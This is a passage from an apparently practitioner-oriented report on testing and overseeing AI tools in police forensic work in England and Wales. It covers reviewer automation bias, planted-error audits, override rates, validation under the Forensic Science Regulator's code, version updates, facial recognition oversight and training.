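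The participants were members of the public judging short written cases, so the percentages don't carry over to a fingerprint bureau. The evidence on revising an opinion is also mixed. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial release. People who judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw it before making any judgement or didn't see it at all.

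### Police officers as reviewers

Little of the research with police officers has measured how many errors they catch. The ACLU describes a study in which 92 senior US officers, with an average of 22 years' experience of approving police reports, read 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. Their guesses about which ones involved AI were no better than a coin flip. A force that wants supervisors to take extra care over AI drafts therefore has to label them. The officers also rated the reports for accuracy, but a reader can't tell from a report alone whether it matches what happened.

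In November 2025, police, officials, academics and companies tried out language models on policing tasks at a workshop held by PROBabLE Futures, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, report that participants preferred video summaries written as time-stamped bullet points to polished narratives. Readers of a narrative tend to infer things that the footage doesn't show, and time stamps help reviewers find the right place in the footage. Participants also wanted plain descriptions, which might state that a suspect entered a room at 5:03pm without suggesting that they did so suspiciously.

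These preferences are sensible, but they are opinions. A force could test them by putting the same false statement into both kinds of summary and counting how many officers notice it.

Ogbonna and colleagues suggest that a large time saving can mean officers are checking carelessly, and that the lack of one can mean they are thinking more carefully. If time savings are this ambiguous, they can't show whether review works, so the force has to count the errors that reviewers catch.

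### What weak review lets through

Suppose a hypothetical tool gives yes-or-no answers on 10,000 items and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer who judges every item independently and catches 90% of the errors leaves 20, while a reviewer who sees the tool's answers first and catches 30% leaves 140. A person reviewed every item in both cases, so a force that reports only this fact does not show how many errors the review caught.

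Now suppose the supplier improves the tool until it gets only 20 of the 10,000 wrong, so the reviewers stop checking. All 20 errors get through, the same number as when careful reviewers checked the worse tool. The force has saved all the reviewing time without losing accuracy, which may be reasonable if it is open about having stopped the checks. But if it still describes the outputs as checked by a person, each remaining error becomes harder for a suspect to challenge.

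### Ways to improve review, and their costs

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers judge each item independently before comparing their judgement with the machine's, but this usually takes the most time. At a minute an item, 10,000 judgements take about 167 hours. Thorne argues that time spent on checking may be necessary in criminal justice.

Some of the extra work also falls on other people. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hertfordshire's witness-statement tool created more work for disclosure officers and prosecutors because they had to disclose every version of a statement. Recording an opinion before and after seeing the machine's answer may create extra versions in the same way.

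If a unit can't afford to judge everything independently, it may do better to review fewer items. Say that glancing at an answer takes a third as long as judging the item afresh. In the same number of hours, reviewers could glance at all 10,000 items and catch 60 errors, or independently judge a random third of them and also catch about 60:

200 × 1/3 × 0.9 = 60

Independent review becomes the better option if the unit can pick items that are more likely than average to be wrong, such as those with scores close to the threshold. It may also be more valuable if the unit picks items where an error would do the most harm.

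A unit can also have someone judge a small random share of items without seeing the machine's answers. If the unit samples 500 of 10,000 items, about ten will be machine errors, and the reviewer will catch nine. This does little to reduce the total number of errors, because about 190 are in the other 9,500 items, but it does show how often the tool is wrong on the unit's own casework. The overrides from ordinary review can't show this, because they leave out the errors that reviewers missed.

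Limiting how much each person reviews should help if attention fades. The right limit depends on the task, and a unit can look for it by inserting known errors throughout the day. If reviewers catch 80% of them in the first two hours and 50% after that, two hours is a reasonable cap. The work will then take longer or need more people, and managers have to accept this or release some items marked as unreviewed.

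Reviewers need time and authority to overrule the machine, but the software can discourage them from doing so. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend. They see its rating and then confirm or modify it, without first recording their own judgement. If confirming takes one click but changing an answer means filling in a form and talking to a manager, busy reviewers will tend to confirm. A unit can reduce this imbalance by asking for a short reason either way.

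Written rules should also tell reviewers what to do when unsure, so that they don't fall back on "assume it's a match". The rules will have little effect if staff expect trouble for delaying a case. Brandner and Louban concluded from interviews with German police that the organisation needed to handle errors better and that responsibility for digital tools often seemed unclear. Reviewers also need enough skill to disagree with the AI. Newer officers may never develop that skill if AI does the groundwork, according to a London Assembly member's report covered in LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*.

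### Planting known errors

To measure how well reviewers catch errors, a unit can add items to which it already knows the answer and show them with a wrong machine output. Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 70%. Another 50 would probably give a slightly different figure, so the unit should also calculate a 95% interval. If p is the share caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96, a standard formula known as the Wilson interval is

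(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 56% to 81%. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, reviewers would miss between about 38 and 88 of the tool's 200 errors. Because 80% is just inside the interval, a unit with an 80% target couldn't rule out that it was meeting that target.

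A reviewer who catches seven of ten planted errors has a detection rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 89%, so managers shouldn't rank staff on a test that small. With 140 caught out of 200, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%.

The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. Invented errors are often too obvious, so a high detection rate on them doesn't show that reviewers will catch real errors. Errors that blind review has found in closed cases are better, although they may also leave out the hardest ones.

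The unit should also plant both serious and trivial errors, and measure the catch rate for each separately. A participant in the workshop that Ogbonna and colleagues describe noted that the inaccurate 5% of a transcript could be the difference between a confession and something innocuous. If reviewers catch every misspelt street name but only half the invented admissions, a combined rate won't show how many of the serious errors they missed.

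The unit also needs items with known correct outputs, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn them, because a reviewer who rejected every output would catch all 50 planted errors. This measurement matters more if the unit tells reviewers which errors they missed. Dietvorst's experiments suggest that seeing a tool fail can make people reluctant to use it even when it is better than they are, and planted errors repeatedly show reviewers apparent failures. Reviewers should know that the unit created these errors and how often the tool is really wrong.

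Planting errors can make reviewers more attentive, because they find errors often enough to keep looking. This helps when the tool rarely errs, but it makes it harder to measure what share of errors reviewers normally catch. Adding 50 planted errors to 200 real ones increases the total by only a quarter, but adding 50 to 20 makes errors three and a half times as common. Reviewers may then be more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

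The unit also has to keep planted items out of live cases. It can use material from closed cases, list every planted item separately, and have the software withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer answers. Reviewers should know the programme exists, but not which items belong to it. The experiment that hid test marks in the normal workload of 23 fingerprint examiners shows that a working bureau can do this.

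### Settling disagreements

In the example of 10,000 items, the independent reviewer catches 180 of the machine's 200 errors. Suppose the reviewer also gets 2% of the other 9,800 items wrong. That adds 196 disagreements in which the machine is right, for a total of 376.

| Rule for settling disagreements | Errors left |
|---|---|
| The machine's answer always stands | 200 |
| The reviewer's answer always stands | 216 |
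| A third person judges blind and is right 90% of the time | About 58 |

A rule that "the human wins" when the two disagree leaves more errors here than having no review at all, even though it sounds safe. If the reviewer got only 0.5% of the other items wrong, the same rule would leave 69 errors. A unit can't know whether the rule helps until it has measured its reviewers' error rates, and the answer may differ between clear and smudged prints. The rule also lets an examiner who knows the investigator's theory overrule only the outputs that contradict it. A rule that "the machine wins" makes the review pointless, and reviewers will soon realise this and make less effort.

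Having a third person judge all 376 disputed items would take about 31 hours at five minutes each. In triage, it is often less work to examine anything that either the reviewer or the machine flagged. The third judgement is most worthwhile when the answer may become evidence, lead to an arrest, or clear a device that the police would then return.

Swofford and Champod leave such conflicts to the laboratory's written procedure. One possible procedure is:

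1. **Record both answers.** The reviewer's answer and reasons go on file before the reviewer sees the machine's answer, along with the machine's score and the software version.
2. **Look for a simple cause.** Somebody checks whether the software processed the wrong file, ran with the wrong settings, or received an image poorer than those used to test it.
3. **Get a blind third judgement.** The third person doesn't know either answer or, if possible, that there is a dispute.
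4. **Name one person to decide.** This should be a senior examiner who is not working on the case, and never the investigator. The decision-maker reads all the answers and reasons, may go against the majority, and writes down why.
5. **Have a default for cases that stay unresolved.** In triage, the unit examines the item. For evidence, it reports the result as inconclusive and records the disagreement.

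The third person should also receive some items on which the reviewer and the machine agreed. This hides which items are in dispute and gives the unit a chance to find some of the 20 errors that both made, which would otherwise never reach a third person.

### Reading override rates

An override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. Most systems can record it automatically, so managers are likely to see it often. It is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether the changes were right.

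Suppose a machine gets 200 of 10,000 answers wrong, and two reviewers each override 200 answers, a rate of 2%. The first corrects 180 of the machine's errors but changes 20 right answers to wrong ones, so 40 errors remain. The second corrects only 20 errors and introduces 180 new ones, so 360 remain.

An override rate does set a limit on how many errors reviewers can be catching, provided the unit knows from blind samples how often the tool is wrong:

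highest possible detection rate = override rate ÷ machine's error rate

If the tool is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers override 0.5% of its answers, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. They may catch fewer, because some of those overrides may replace correct answers.

A low override rate is hard to interpret without a measured error rate. Catalan officials disagree with the risk-assessment tool RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. Agudo and colleagues treat this as a sign of excessive compliance, because only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. But a high-risk rating is not a prediction that a particular person will reoffend. If the average prisoner had a 6% chance of reoffending, it would be correct to rate a group with an 18% chance as high-risk. Finding out whether officials should disagree more often would require comparing outcomes in cases where they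 disagreed with outcomes in similar cases where they agreed.

A change in the override rate is more informative than its level, although it can have several causes. If overrides fall by half, the tool may have improved, the cases may have become easier, or reviewers may have stopped checking the tool's output. Planting known errors among the cases helps to separate these explanations. If reviewers still catch 70% of the planted errors, the tool or the cases have probably changed. If they catch fewer than before, the review has probably become less effective.

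## Testing a tool before use and after every change

Planted errors and override rates show how a tool and its reviewers perform once casework has begun. By then a bad tool may already have affected a case, so a unit needs to do most of its testing before first use and repeat some of it whenever the software changes.

Forensic scientists divide this testing into validation, which shows that a method works for its stated purpose, and verification, which shows that it works with one laboratory's staff, procedures and data. A supplier or a national body can do much of the validation for all laboratories, but only the laboratory itself can show that its analysts get the same results.

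### The order of work

1. State the purpose: the question the tool will answer, the material it will work on, and the uses that are out of bounds.
2. Question the supplier.
3. Validate the method on cases with known answers.
4. Verify it locally, with the analysts who will use it.
5. Run the tool in the background on live cases, where nobody working on the case sees its output.
6. Pilot it with a few analysts and one type of case.
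7. Approve a particular version for particular uses.
8. Monitor both the tool and the people using it.
9. Withdraw it if the results fall below a limit set at approval.

A unit can stop at any step, but a force that signs a three-year contract before validating the tool will find it hard to act on a bad result.

A tool's purpose has to be specific enough to test. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), a statutory code of practice in force since October 2025, recommends single, testable statements of what a method will do, each marked as essential or desirable. For example, "Flag at least 95% of abuse images on phones from our own cases, including images that are not in any police collection" is easier to test than "Help investigators review phones faster" because it sets a pass mark.

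### Seven conditions

Swofford and Champod think asking only whether a method "has been validated" is too narrow. They set seven conditions for introducing an algorithm responsibly. The last column shows how each condition applies to tools that make judgements.

| Condition | What Swofford and Champod ask for | What it means for a tool that makes judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Practitioners, lawyers and, if possible, the public understand probability and uncertainty | An analyst can explain why a score of 0.87 may not mean an 87% chance |
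| Training | Users know which features the software uses, how its output varies, and the conditions under which testers measured its performance | Users of a black box at least know what kinds of material it handles badly |
| Protocols | Public written rules cover inputs, interpretation, reporting and conflicts | The rules also fix the threshold, the settings and any standard prompts |
| Validation | Tests use samples with known answers that resemble casework and played no part in training | The results give error rates, with their uncertainty, at the threshold the unit will use |
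| Verification | Evidence shows that the results hold for these users, protocols and surroundings | Analysts take the test with the tool |
| Competency | Each person meets a minimum standard before using the tool on casework | The test includes wrong outputs that the person has to reject |
| Monitoring | Proficiency tests, audits and software checks continue during use | The unit regularly reruns a fixed set of items and looks for changed answers |

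A tool can meet the fourth condition and still fail in use. For example, the published error rates no longer apply if examiners enter marks much more smudged than those in the validation tests. Only protocols, training and audits would prevent or reveal this.

### Questions for the supplier

At a February 2026 meeting of the Regulator's digital forensics group, a member warned that companies were offering police large amounts of new technology without enough testing, according to the minutes, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group (DFSG) meeting* (2026). A unit can learn a lot by asking these questions before it signs anything:

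- What did you train the software on, and could it include any of our test material?
- What did you test it on, what share of the items were relevant, and how did you establish the right answers?
- How many items did it miss and wrongly flag at the threshold you recommend?
- What happens to files it cannot read?
- Does the same input always give the same output?
- How often do you change the software, how much notice do you give, and can we keep the old version?
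- May we, an independent tester and a defence expert run it and publish the results?

Suppliers sometimes respond to the last question by citing commercial confidentiality. Under the code, confidentiality does not override the duty of disclosure, and a refusal to disclose may prevent a laboratory from using the method. A laboratory is much better off learning of a refusal before buying the tool than during a trial.

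### Validation and local verification

The code's definition of a method can include the analyst's actions as well as the software, so a laboratory has to validate the software within the procedure people will use it in. It must set its acceptance criteria before the experiments start. If the method misses any of them, the laboratory must either abandon it or amend it and reconsider how much of the validation to repeat before continuing. The code mentions the risk that a laboratory retesting on the same items will tune the method to the test. Someone who neither developed the method nor ran the validation must then evaluate the results.

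A pass mark also has to allow for chance. Suppose the criterion is 95% recall, and the tool finds 96 of 100 relevant images. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 98%, so the test doesn't show that the tool meets the criterion. The lower end of the interval has to be at least 95%, as it would be if the tool found 965 of 1,000 relevant images.

A laboratory can adopt someone else's validation if it checks that the data are adequate, reliable and relevant to its own needs. This avoids a lot of duplicated work. The Forensic Capability Network, which supports police forensic work, has produced validation templates and has validated the digital evidence program Magnet AXIOM on Windows 11.

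The code's definition of verification allows a laboratory to confirm that a method is fit by assessing existing documents, without an experiment. That may be enough for a program that copies files, but if a tool makes judgements, it leaves out the people who will accept or reject them. The code's section on digital forensics adds a final requirement to demonstrate that the method works in the hands of the intended staff, and a laboratory should take this literally.

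### Testing the analyst and the tool together

As Forensic Science Regulator, Pugh (2024) asked in *Using AI in forensic science* whether practitioners were still in control and whether expert opinion was becoming a joint product of artificial and human intelligence. If it is, testing the software alone does not measure the error rate of the opinion presented in court.

A unit needs results on comparable cases for the tool alone, analysts alone, and analysts with the tool. It can get them by dividing the test cases into two sets. Half the analysts judge the first set unaided and the second with the tool, and the other half do the reverse. No analyst sees a case twice, and any difference in difficulty between the sets largely cancels out.

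Suppose the tool alone gets 94% of cases right and analysts alone get 90%. If analysts with the tool get 96%, the combination is worth having. If they get 92%, they do better than they would alone but worse than the tool would alone. Carragher and Hancock found this pattern when participants compared faces with help from a simulated system. In a trial that compared only analysts with and without the tool, such a result would look like a success.

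Differences this small take a lot of cases to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling 92% from 94%, a unit would need about 2,500 judgements in each condition, and more once it allowed for differences between analysts. Few bureaux could manage that alone, but several could pool their results. According to a newsletter from the Forensic Science Regulator, laboratories are typically expected under the code to take part in proficiency tests or joint exercises where they exist. An exercise on locating phones from mast data has grown to include up to 40 organisations.

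Good test cases are hard to find. A laboratory can collect marks from volunteers' fingers, or load a phone with messages it has written, and know the right answers. But such material is often cleaner than real evidence. Closed cases are more realistic, but their recorded answers may be only what examiners concluded at the time, including any mistakes. Using both and reporting the results separately is probably the best compromise. The code calls for simulated material first, then real casework where the law and the owners of the material permit it. With language models, the laboratory should also keep its test cases private, because developers may train the next version on anything published.

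### Results that an average conceals

Suppose a tool finds 1,903 of 2,000 relevant messages, a recall of 95%. The relevant messages include 1,900 in English, of which the tool finds 1,843 (97%), and 100 in Romanian, of which it finds only 60. A force could truthfully report 95% recall and still miss two in five of the relevant messages on a Romanian speaker's phone.

The unit should decide how to break down its results before looking at them, since anyone who compares enough groups will find a difference by chance. Nearly every test should break results down by image quality, language and demographic group. Other categories depend on the tool, such as the messaging app, the number of people speaking or the size of the database. For software that detects people or objects in video, the code requires a laboratory to consider how video quality affects the rates of detection and false alarms,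 and to explain the risks to whoever commissioned the work.

Demographic differences in error rates can have a large effect. If face recognition software wrongly matches members of one group five times as often as others at the same threshold, innocent people in that group face about five times the risk from each search. The College of Policing's guidance on testing after deployment, *Impact evaluation* (2025), advises forces to map which groups a tool could affect differently and design the evaluation to detect those differences. It adds that bias can appear during roll-out even if laboratory tests found none, for example because officers use the tool more in some neighbourhoods.

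Small groups need more test items than random sampling would give them. If a tool makes no errors on 30 items from a group, its error rate for that group could still be about 10%, by the rule of three.

### From background running to approval

In a background run, the tool processes live cases while analysts work as usual, and somebody later compares its results with theirs. This shows how well the tool handles the unit's real mix of devices, languages and damaged files.

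The unit must decide in advance what to do if the tool finds something important that the analyst missed. Ignoring an image of a child at risk to protect the validity of a test would be indefensible. Someone outside the case should promptly review serious disagreements between the tool and the analyst, pass on anything that matters, and record how it was found. The results may also fall under the duty of disclosure.

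During the pilot, analysts start to use the output. The code requires a laboratory that pilots a method on live work to tell whoever commissioned the work and to state the method's status in its reports. The College of Policing considers a randomised trial the strongest way to measure a tool's effect. It also wants evaluators to find out whether the people reviewing the output add any judgement of their own, and how staff use the time saved.

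Approval should cover one version of the tool, with its settings, for a list of uses. The code calls for a plain-language statement of the method's strengths and limitations, preferably no longer than two sides of A4. The laboratory must keep the validation report for 30 years after it last uses the method. The statement is a good place to list the results that would trigger withdrawal, such as recall below 90% on the monthly test, because these limits are easier to agree on before anyone depends on the tool. The College of Policing leaves the chief constable to decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risks.

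When a unit withdraws a tool, it also has to work out which past cases the tool may have affected. According to the code, a flawed method can force a review of hundreds or thousands of results. A unit that has recorded the software version with every result can limit the review to results from the affected versions.

### When a new version is better on average

Suppose a unit keeps 2,000 archived images with known answers, and its current classifier gets 200 of them wrong. The supplier releases a new version that corrects 50 of those errors but makes 30 new ones. The new version therefore gets 180 wrong, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91%.

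McNemar's test shows whether such a gain could easily be chance. It ignores the items on which both versions were right or both were wrong, and looks only at the 80 whose result changed. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to improve as to get worse:

χ² = (|50 − 30| − 1)² ÷ (50 + 30) = 361 ÷ 80 ≈ 4.5

This gives p ≈ 0.03, meaning that two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. The new version is probably better, though the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

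But an update can shift errors to images that analysts check less carefully. Say 1,500 of the images are clear and 500 are poor. The old version got only 20 clear images wrong, so analysts learned to trust it on those and now catch 10% of its errors. It got 180 poor images wrong, so they check those carefully and catch 80% of the errors. The update corrects 50 errors, all on poor images, and introduces 30 new ones, all on clear images.

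| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on clear images | 20 | 50 |
| Errors on poor images | 180 | 130 |
| All errors by the software | 200 | 180 |
| Clear-image errors that analysts miss | 18 | 45 |
| Poor-image errors that analysts miss | 36 | 26 |
| All errors that get past the analysts | 54 | 71 |

The software makes 10% fewer errors, but 31% more errors reach the investigator. Real results would be less clear-cut, and analysts might eventually notice the problem and adjust, but nobody could see it in the average error rate.

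A person should therefore look at every item whose result changed, in this example 80 images, which takes less than an hour. If the new errors have something in common, the unit can reject the update, keep the old version for that kind of material, or warn analysts and test them again. A warning alone may not be enough, because analysts may keep the habits they formed with the old version.

### Updates that arrive without notice

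A laboratory can retest a tool after an update only if it knows the update has happened. Under the code, a laboratory validates a method in a specific configuration, and changing any part of that configuration, including the operating system, could void the validation. Even a patch to one tool can cause errors in another that uses its output, and the code gives the example of a date stamp that looks plausible but is wrong. Small changes may need only a risk assessment and a check against the original validation, but any change that could affect results requires revalidation.

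Some sensible rules for a unit are:

- Require notice in the contract, with a list of what changed and access to the old version until testing is complete.
- Turn off automatic updates where the unit runs the software itself. Install urgent security patches quickly, but rerun the fixed test set the same day.
- Treat a new threshold, prompt, language pack or reference database as a new version.
- If the supplier runs the software on its own servers, rerun a fixed set of archived items before each batch of casework. Where software should always give the same answer, a single changed answer shows that something is different.
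- After an unannounced change, stop using the tool for evidence until the unit has compared the versions. Triage can sometimes continue if analysts check a larger sample of what the tool passes over.
- List the cases processed since the last clean check, and re-examine those in which the tool's answer mattered.

If a supplier will not agree to the first rule, its product may still be useful for generating leads, but a laboratory would struggle to defend using it for evidence.

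### New Zealand's framework

A laboratory can only track changes to tools it knows it has, so New Zealand's public forensic institute keeps a register. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Forensic Science* (Stacey, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reviewed existing AI guidelines and found that they shared many principles but lacked the detail an organisation needs to apply them. Its own framework has three parts. According to ESR's *Institute of Environmental Science and Research inspired by the Algorithm Charter*, published under the institute's former name, guidelines explain the purpose and process, a questionnaire covers what to consider at each stage of a project's life, and the register lists AI work under way or already in use.

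Stacey and colleagues apply the framework to Lumi Drug Scan, which detects illicit drugs in real time. PHF Science's *Lumi™ Drug Scan information leaflet* describes the system as a handheld scanner, a mobile app, and a cloud service with a reference library of drugs. A change to any of these could alter a result, so a useful register entry would give the version of each.

Asking questions throughout a project works better than a single approval at the start when the software keeps changing. But a completed questionnaire shows only that people considered the risks. They still need test results to know how large those risks are.

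### Standards written for stable methods

Many forensic activities in England and Wales require accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses the laboratories, and the Forensic Science Regulator's *Method validation in digital forensics* calls method validation a key requirement for accreditation. According to the Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026), version 2 of its code takes precedence over the standard because the Regulator now decides which ISO standards apply and how to interpret them.

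These arrangements suit a chemical test that stays the same for years. UKAS has to assess each accredited activity at least once in a four-year cycle, and a supplier might replace a language model several times in that period. The code covers changes between assessments, but it relies on the laboratory to notice and test them.

Tools whose answers vary are harder to test. The code tells laboratories to treat most digital methods like measurements, which should give consistent results with a stated uncertainty. This suits a classifier fairly well, but not an agent that answers questions about a phone, because its answers can change from run to run. The code's rules for interpretive methods, such as comparing handwriting, may be a better starting point. They require tests on representative material with known answers, and evidence that different practitioners reach compatible results. A laboratory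 could similarly test whether repeated runs of one model give compatible results.

A test would need to measure consistency as well as accuracy. A tool that is right 90% of the time might fail on the same 10% of questions in every run, or it might have a one-in-ten chance of failing on any question in each run. In the second case, it would answer only about 59% of questions correctly in all five of five runs (0.9⁵). Random variation also makes versions harder to compare, because some results would have changed even without an update. Running each version several times helps to separate the effects of the update from random variation.

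The Forensic Science Regulator's advisers have not settled how to validate such tools. The minutes of their May 2026 meeting, *Digital Forensics Specialist Group (DFSG) meeting* (2026), record a view that classification may be easier to assess than open-ended question answering, and that units will need to keep prompts, outputs and the steps of each decision. The group had little information about how forensic units were using AI. Members also noted that triage tools are sometimes used outside accredited settings, without consistent standards or training. Facial recognition is currently outside the Regulator's code, although the Regulator would like to consider including it. A new version of the code could follow in 2027.

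In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops standards and tests but does not regulate forensic laboratories. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and covers AI in general. NIST also helped to fund a July 2025 symposium for forensic practitioners and AI specialists. The symposium was part of a project, described in RTI International's *Harnessing AI for Forensics*, to write guidelines for agencies that are evaluating and managing AI. NIST has long tested face recognition algorithms that developers submit and published their error rates. Those figures are more independent than a supplier's own, but they measure the algorithm without an examiner, so a bureau that relies on them still has to test its staff with the tool.

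## Roles, training and responsibility in the organisation

Someone has to run these tests, read the results and withdraw a tool that fails. In England and Wales, chief officers decide when and how their forces use AI, and answer for it to elected police and crime commissioners, according to the government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). But a chief officer is unlikely to notice when a classifier's recall drops, so the force has to give this work to people who can, and record their names.

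### Who answers for what

| Role | Answers for | Needs to be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Chief officer | The decision to use the tool, and the risk the force accepts | Refuse a tool that other forces have bought |
| Owner of the tool | Its purpose, settings, versions and approved uses | Suspend it the same day |
| Analyst | How they used it in this case, and the finding | Work without it when it doesn't suit the material |
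| Reviewer | An independent judgement of the result | Disagree without having to justify the delay |
| Investigator | Finding independent evidence before acting on a lead | Ask the analyst what the result means |
| Quality manager | Tests, audits and error reports | Go straight to the chief officer |
| Supplier | Notice of changes, and an honest account of the tool's limits | Learn of errors that its customers find |

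The tool's owner should be one person who understands the work, rather than a committee or whichever department pays for the licence. A small force can combine some of these roles, but the quality manager should not also own the tool, because they would then be auditing their own decisions.

The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) recommends a single point of contact for suppliers and a central register of the AI in each force. Both make it harder for a force to adopt a tool that nobody is responsible for. Outside scrutiny is only advisory under the College's *Governance* (2025), so a chief constable who follows an ethics panel's advice is still responsible for the decision.

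If no one in a force is responsible for a tool, staff can start using it without oversight, as happened at the Metropolitan Police. Officers and staff used Auror, a platform on which retailers share crime data with police, although the force had never formally procured, approved or adopted it. The Met had about 500 accounts, 375 of them active, and could not produce an audit trail, according to Professional Security's *Data protection watchdog reprimands Met*. It suspended Auror in September 2024 and reinstated it in January 2026 with a contract, training and a data protection assessment. The reprimand was about data protection rather than AI, but a free trial of an AI tool could spread through a force in the same way.

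### How responsibility gets lost

Several organisations are involved in a face search of the Police National Database. The Home Office procured the algorithm, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) has changed the match threshold. A licensed user runs the search, and the result goes to an investigator who may never have seen the software.

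In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on the use of facial recognition after visiting seven forces and the National Crime Agency. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* attributes part of the problem to uneven training and to forces relying on limited national guidance.

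Less experienced investigators understood the limits of facial recognition least and were also more likely to request a search, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, about a third did not know that a match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Only 13% of eligible users responded, so the true share could be quite different. Investigators who receive the results but have no access to the database may well know less.

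Printing "intelligence only" on the result is easy, but people stop reading standard warnings. When a lead results in an arrest, the custody officer, who has to authorise detention, could provide a stronger safeguard by asking the investigator to name one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance.

It can also become unclear who is responsible when somebody changes a setting. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that, at the threshold then in use, the database's algorithm would return more false matches for some demographic groups. Police leaders raised the threshold, which reduced both false matches and successful ones. The NPCC told chief constables about the change in November 2024, and later that month it lowered the threshold after police gave operational feedback.

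A lower threshold can be the right choice, but this feedback was bound to be one-sided. Officers notice when searches stop producing suspects but seldom learn that a candidate was innocent, and nobody asks the innocent candidates. The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Whoever changes a threshold should therefore sign a note stating how they expect it to affect false matches and missed matches for each demographic group, and send it to every force that uses the system.

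A supplier's change is harder to spot. If an update lowers a classifier's default threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, the analyst may assume that the owner approved it, the owner may assume that the supplier would have mentioned anything important, and the quality manager may run the monthly test on the old setting. Nobody then checks the change, even though all three have done their jobs as they understood them. The notice clause in the contract should therefore name the owner as the person to tell.

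Audits are supposed to catch what staff miss. Police forces have to audit 1% of their face-search records, but according to LBC's figures, only 12 of the 43 forces did so, ten of which audited more than required. Of the other 31, seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not get into the database, and 22 sent an incomplete return or none.

A flat 1% audit rate also works poorly for forces that search rarely. Several made fewer than 1,000 requests in the year to March 2026, so they would audit ten at most. If one search in 20 were improper, an audit of ten would find none about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A force with 25,000 searches would audit 250 and almost certainly find some. Requiring every force to audit at least 100 searches, or all of them if it makes fewer, would cut a small force's chance of finding none to below 1%.

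### What training has to achieve

A trained analyst should be able to do the following, and a unit can test each of them:

- **Predict failure.** Shown 20 files, the analyst picks out the ones that the tool is likely to get wrong.
- **Read a score.** The analyst can explain why 0.87 may mean different things on two phones.
- **Disagree.** The analyst rejects wrong outputs and keeps right ones, including when a senior colleague has accepted the wrong one.
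- **Explain.** The analyst can tell a lawyer what the tool did, what it can't do and how it affected the finding.

One analyst whom Ng and colleagues interviewed worried about having to tell a court, "Oh, the computer did it". Investigators need a shorter course, mostly on what a lead is and which evidence counts as independent of it.

Evidence on whether training works is mixed. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), Alice Towler and colleagues reviewed 11 courses for police and security staff and tested four of them on 152 novices and 236 practitioners. Courses of an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93% of trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course produced small gains on some tests. Face comparison may be unusually hard to teach because people differ so much in natural ability, and learning to read an AI system's score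 is probably easier. Even so, the gap between trainees' beliefs and their results is a good reason not to judge any course by its feedback forms.

Practice with a tool that sometimes fails looks more promising than general courses. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered rare software failures during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small and did not involve policing, but it supports spending training time on real examples of the tool being wrong, which general courses can't provide.

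Much of the national training is general. *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (College of Policing, 2025) describes the College's e-learning on AI fundamentals, which covers general principles, productivity, crime prevention and criminal uses of AI. This is a reasonable introduction, but an analyst can't learn from it that one particular classifier misses screenshots of video calls. Even general training doesn't reach everyone. Nearly two-thirds of the database users in the Home Office survey could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. The ICO, the data protection regulator, audited five forces and also found room to strengthen training and keep policies up to date (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). The inspectorate wants mandatory training in place by December 2027.

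### Loss of skill

Training gives people the ability to question a tool, but they may lose that ability once the tool does most of the work. Niki Osborne made this case in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence* in May 2026. Osborne studies cognitive bias and human factors at New Zealand's public forensic institute and uses AI tools every day.

Osborne's argument begins with cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. People who offload drafting and interpretation practise them less. AI output also reads smoothly, and people tend to find smooth text credible even when the reasoning is poor. Each correct output makes the next one seem less worth checking. Eventually a scientist may approve results without being able to explain them or recognise when they are wrong. Osborne concludes that laboratories should ask "What must humans still be able to do well?" instead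 of asking whether a human is in the loop.

Osborne supports this with personal experience and established psychology, but offers no measurements of forensic staff. The argument also combines two problems, inattention and loss of skill. Inattention can set in within an afternoon, and experiments on automation bias have measured it, while skill is lost over months or years. If the unit makes reviewers judge first, inattentive reviewers can still do the job, but those who have lost the skill will get it wrong.

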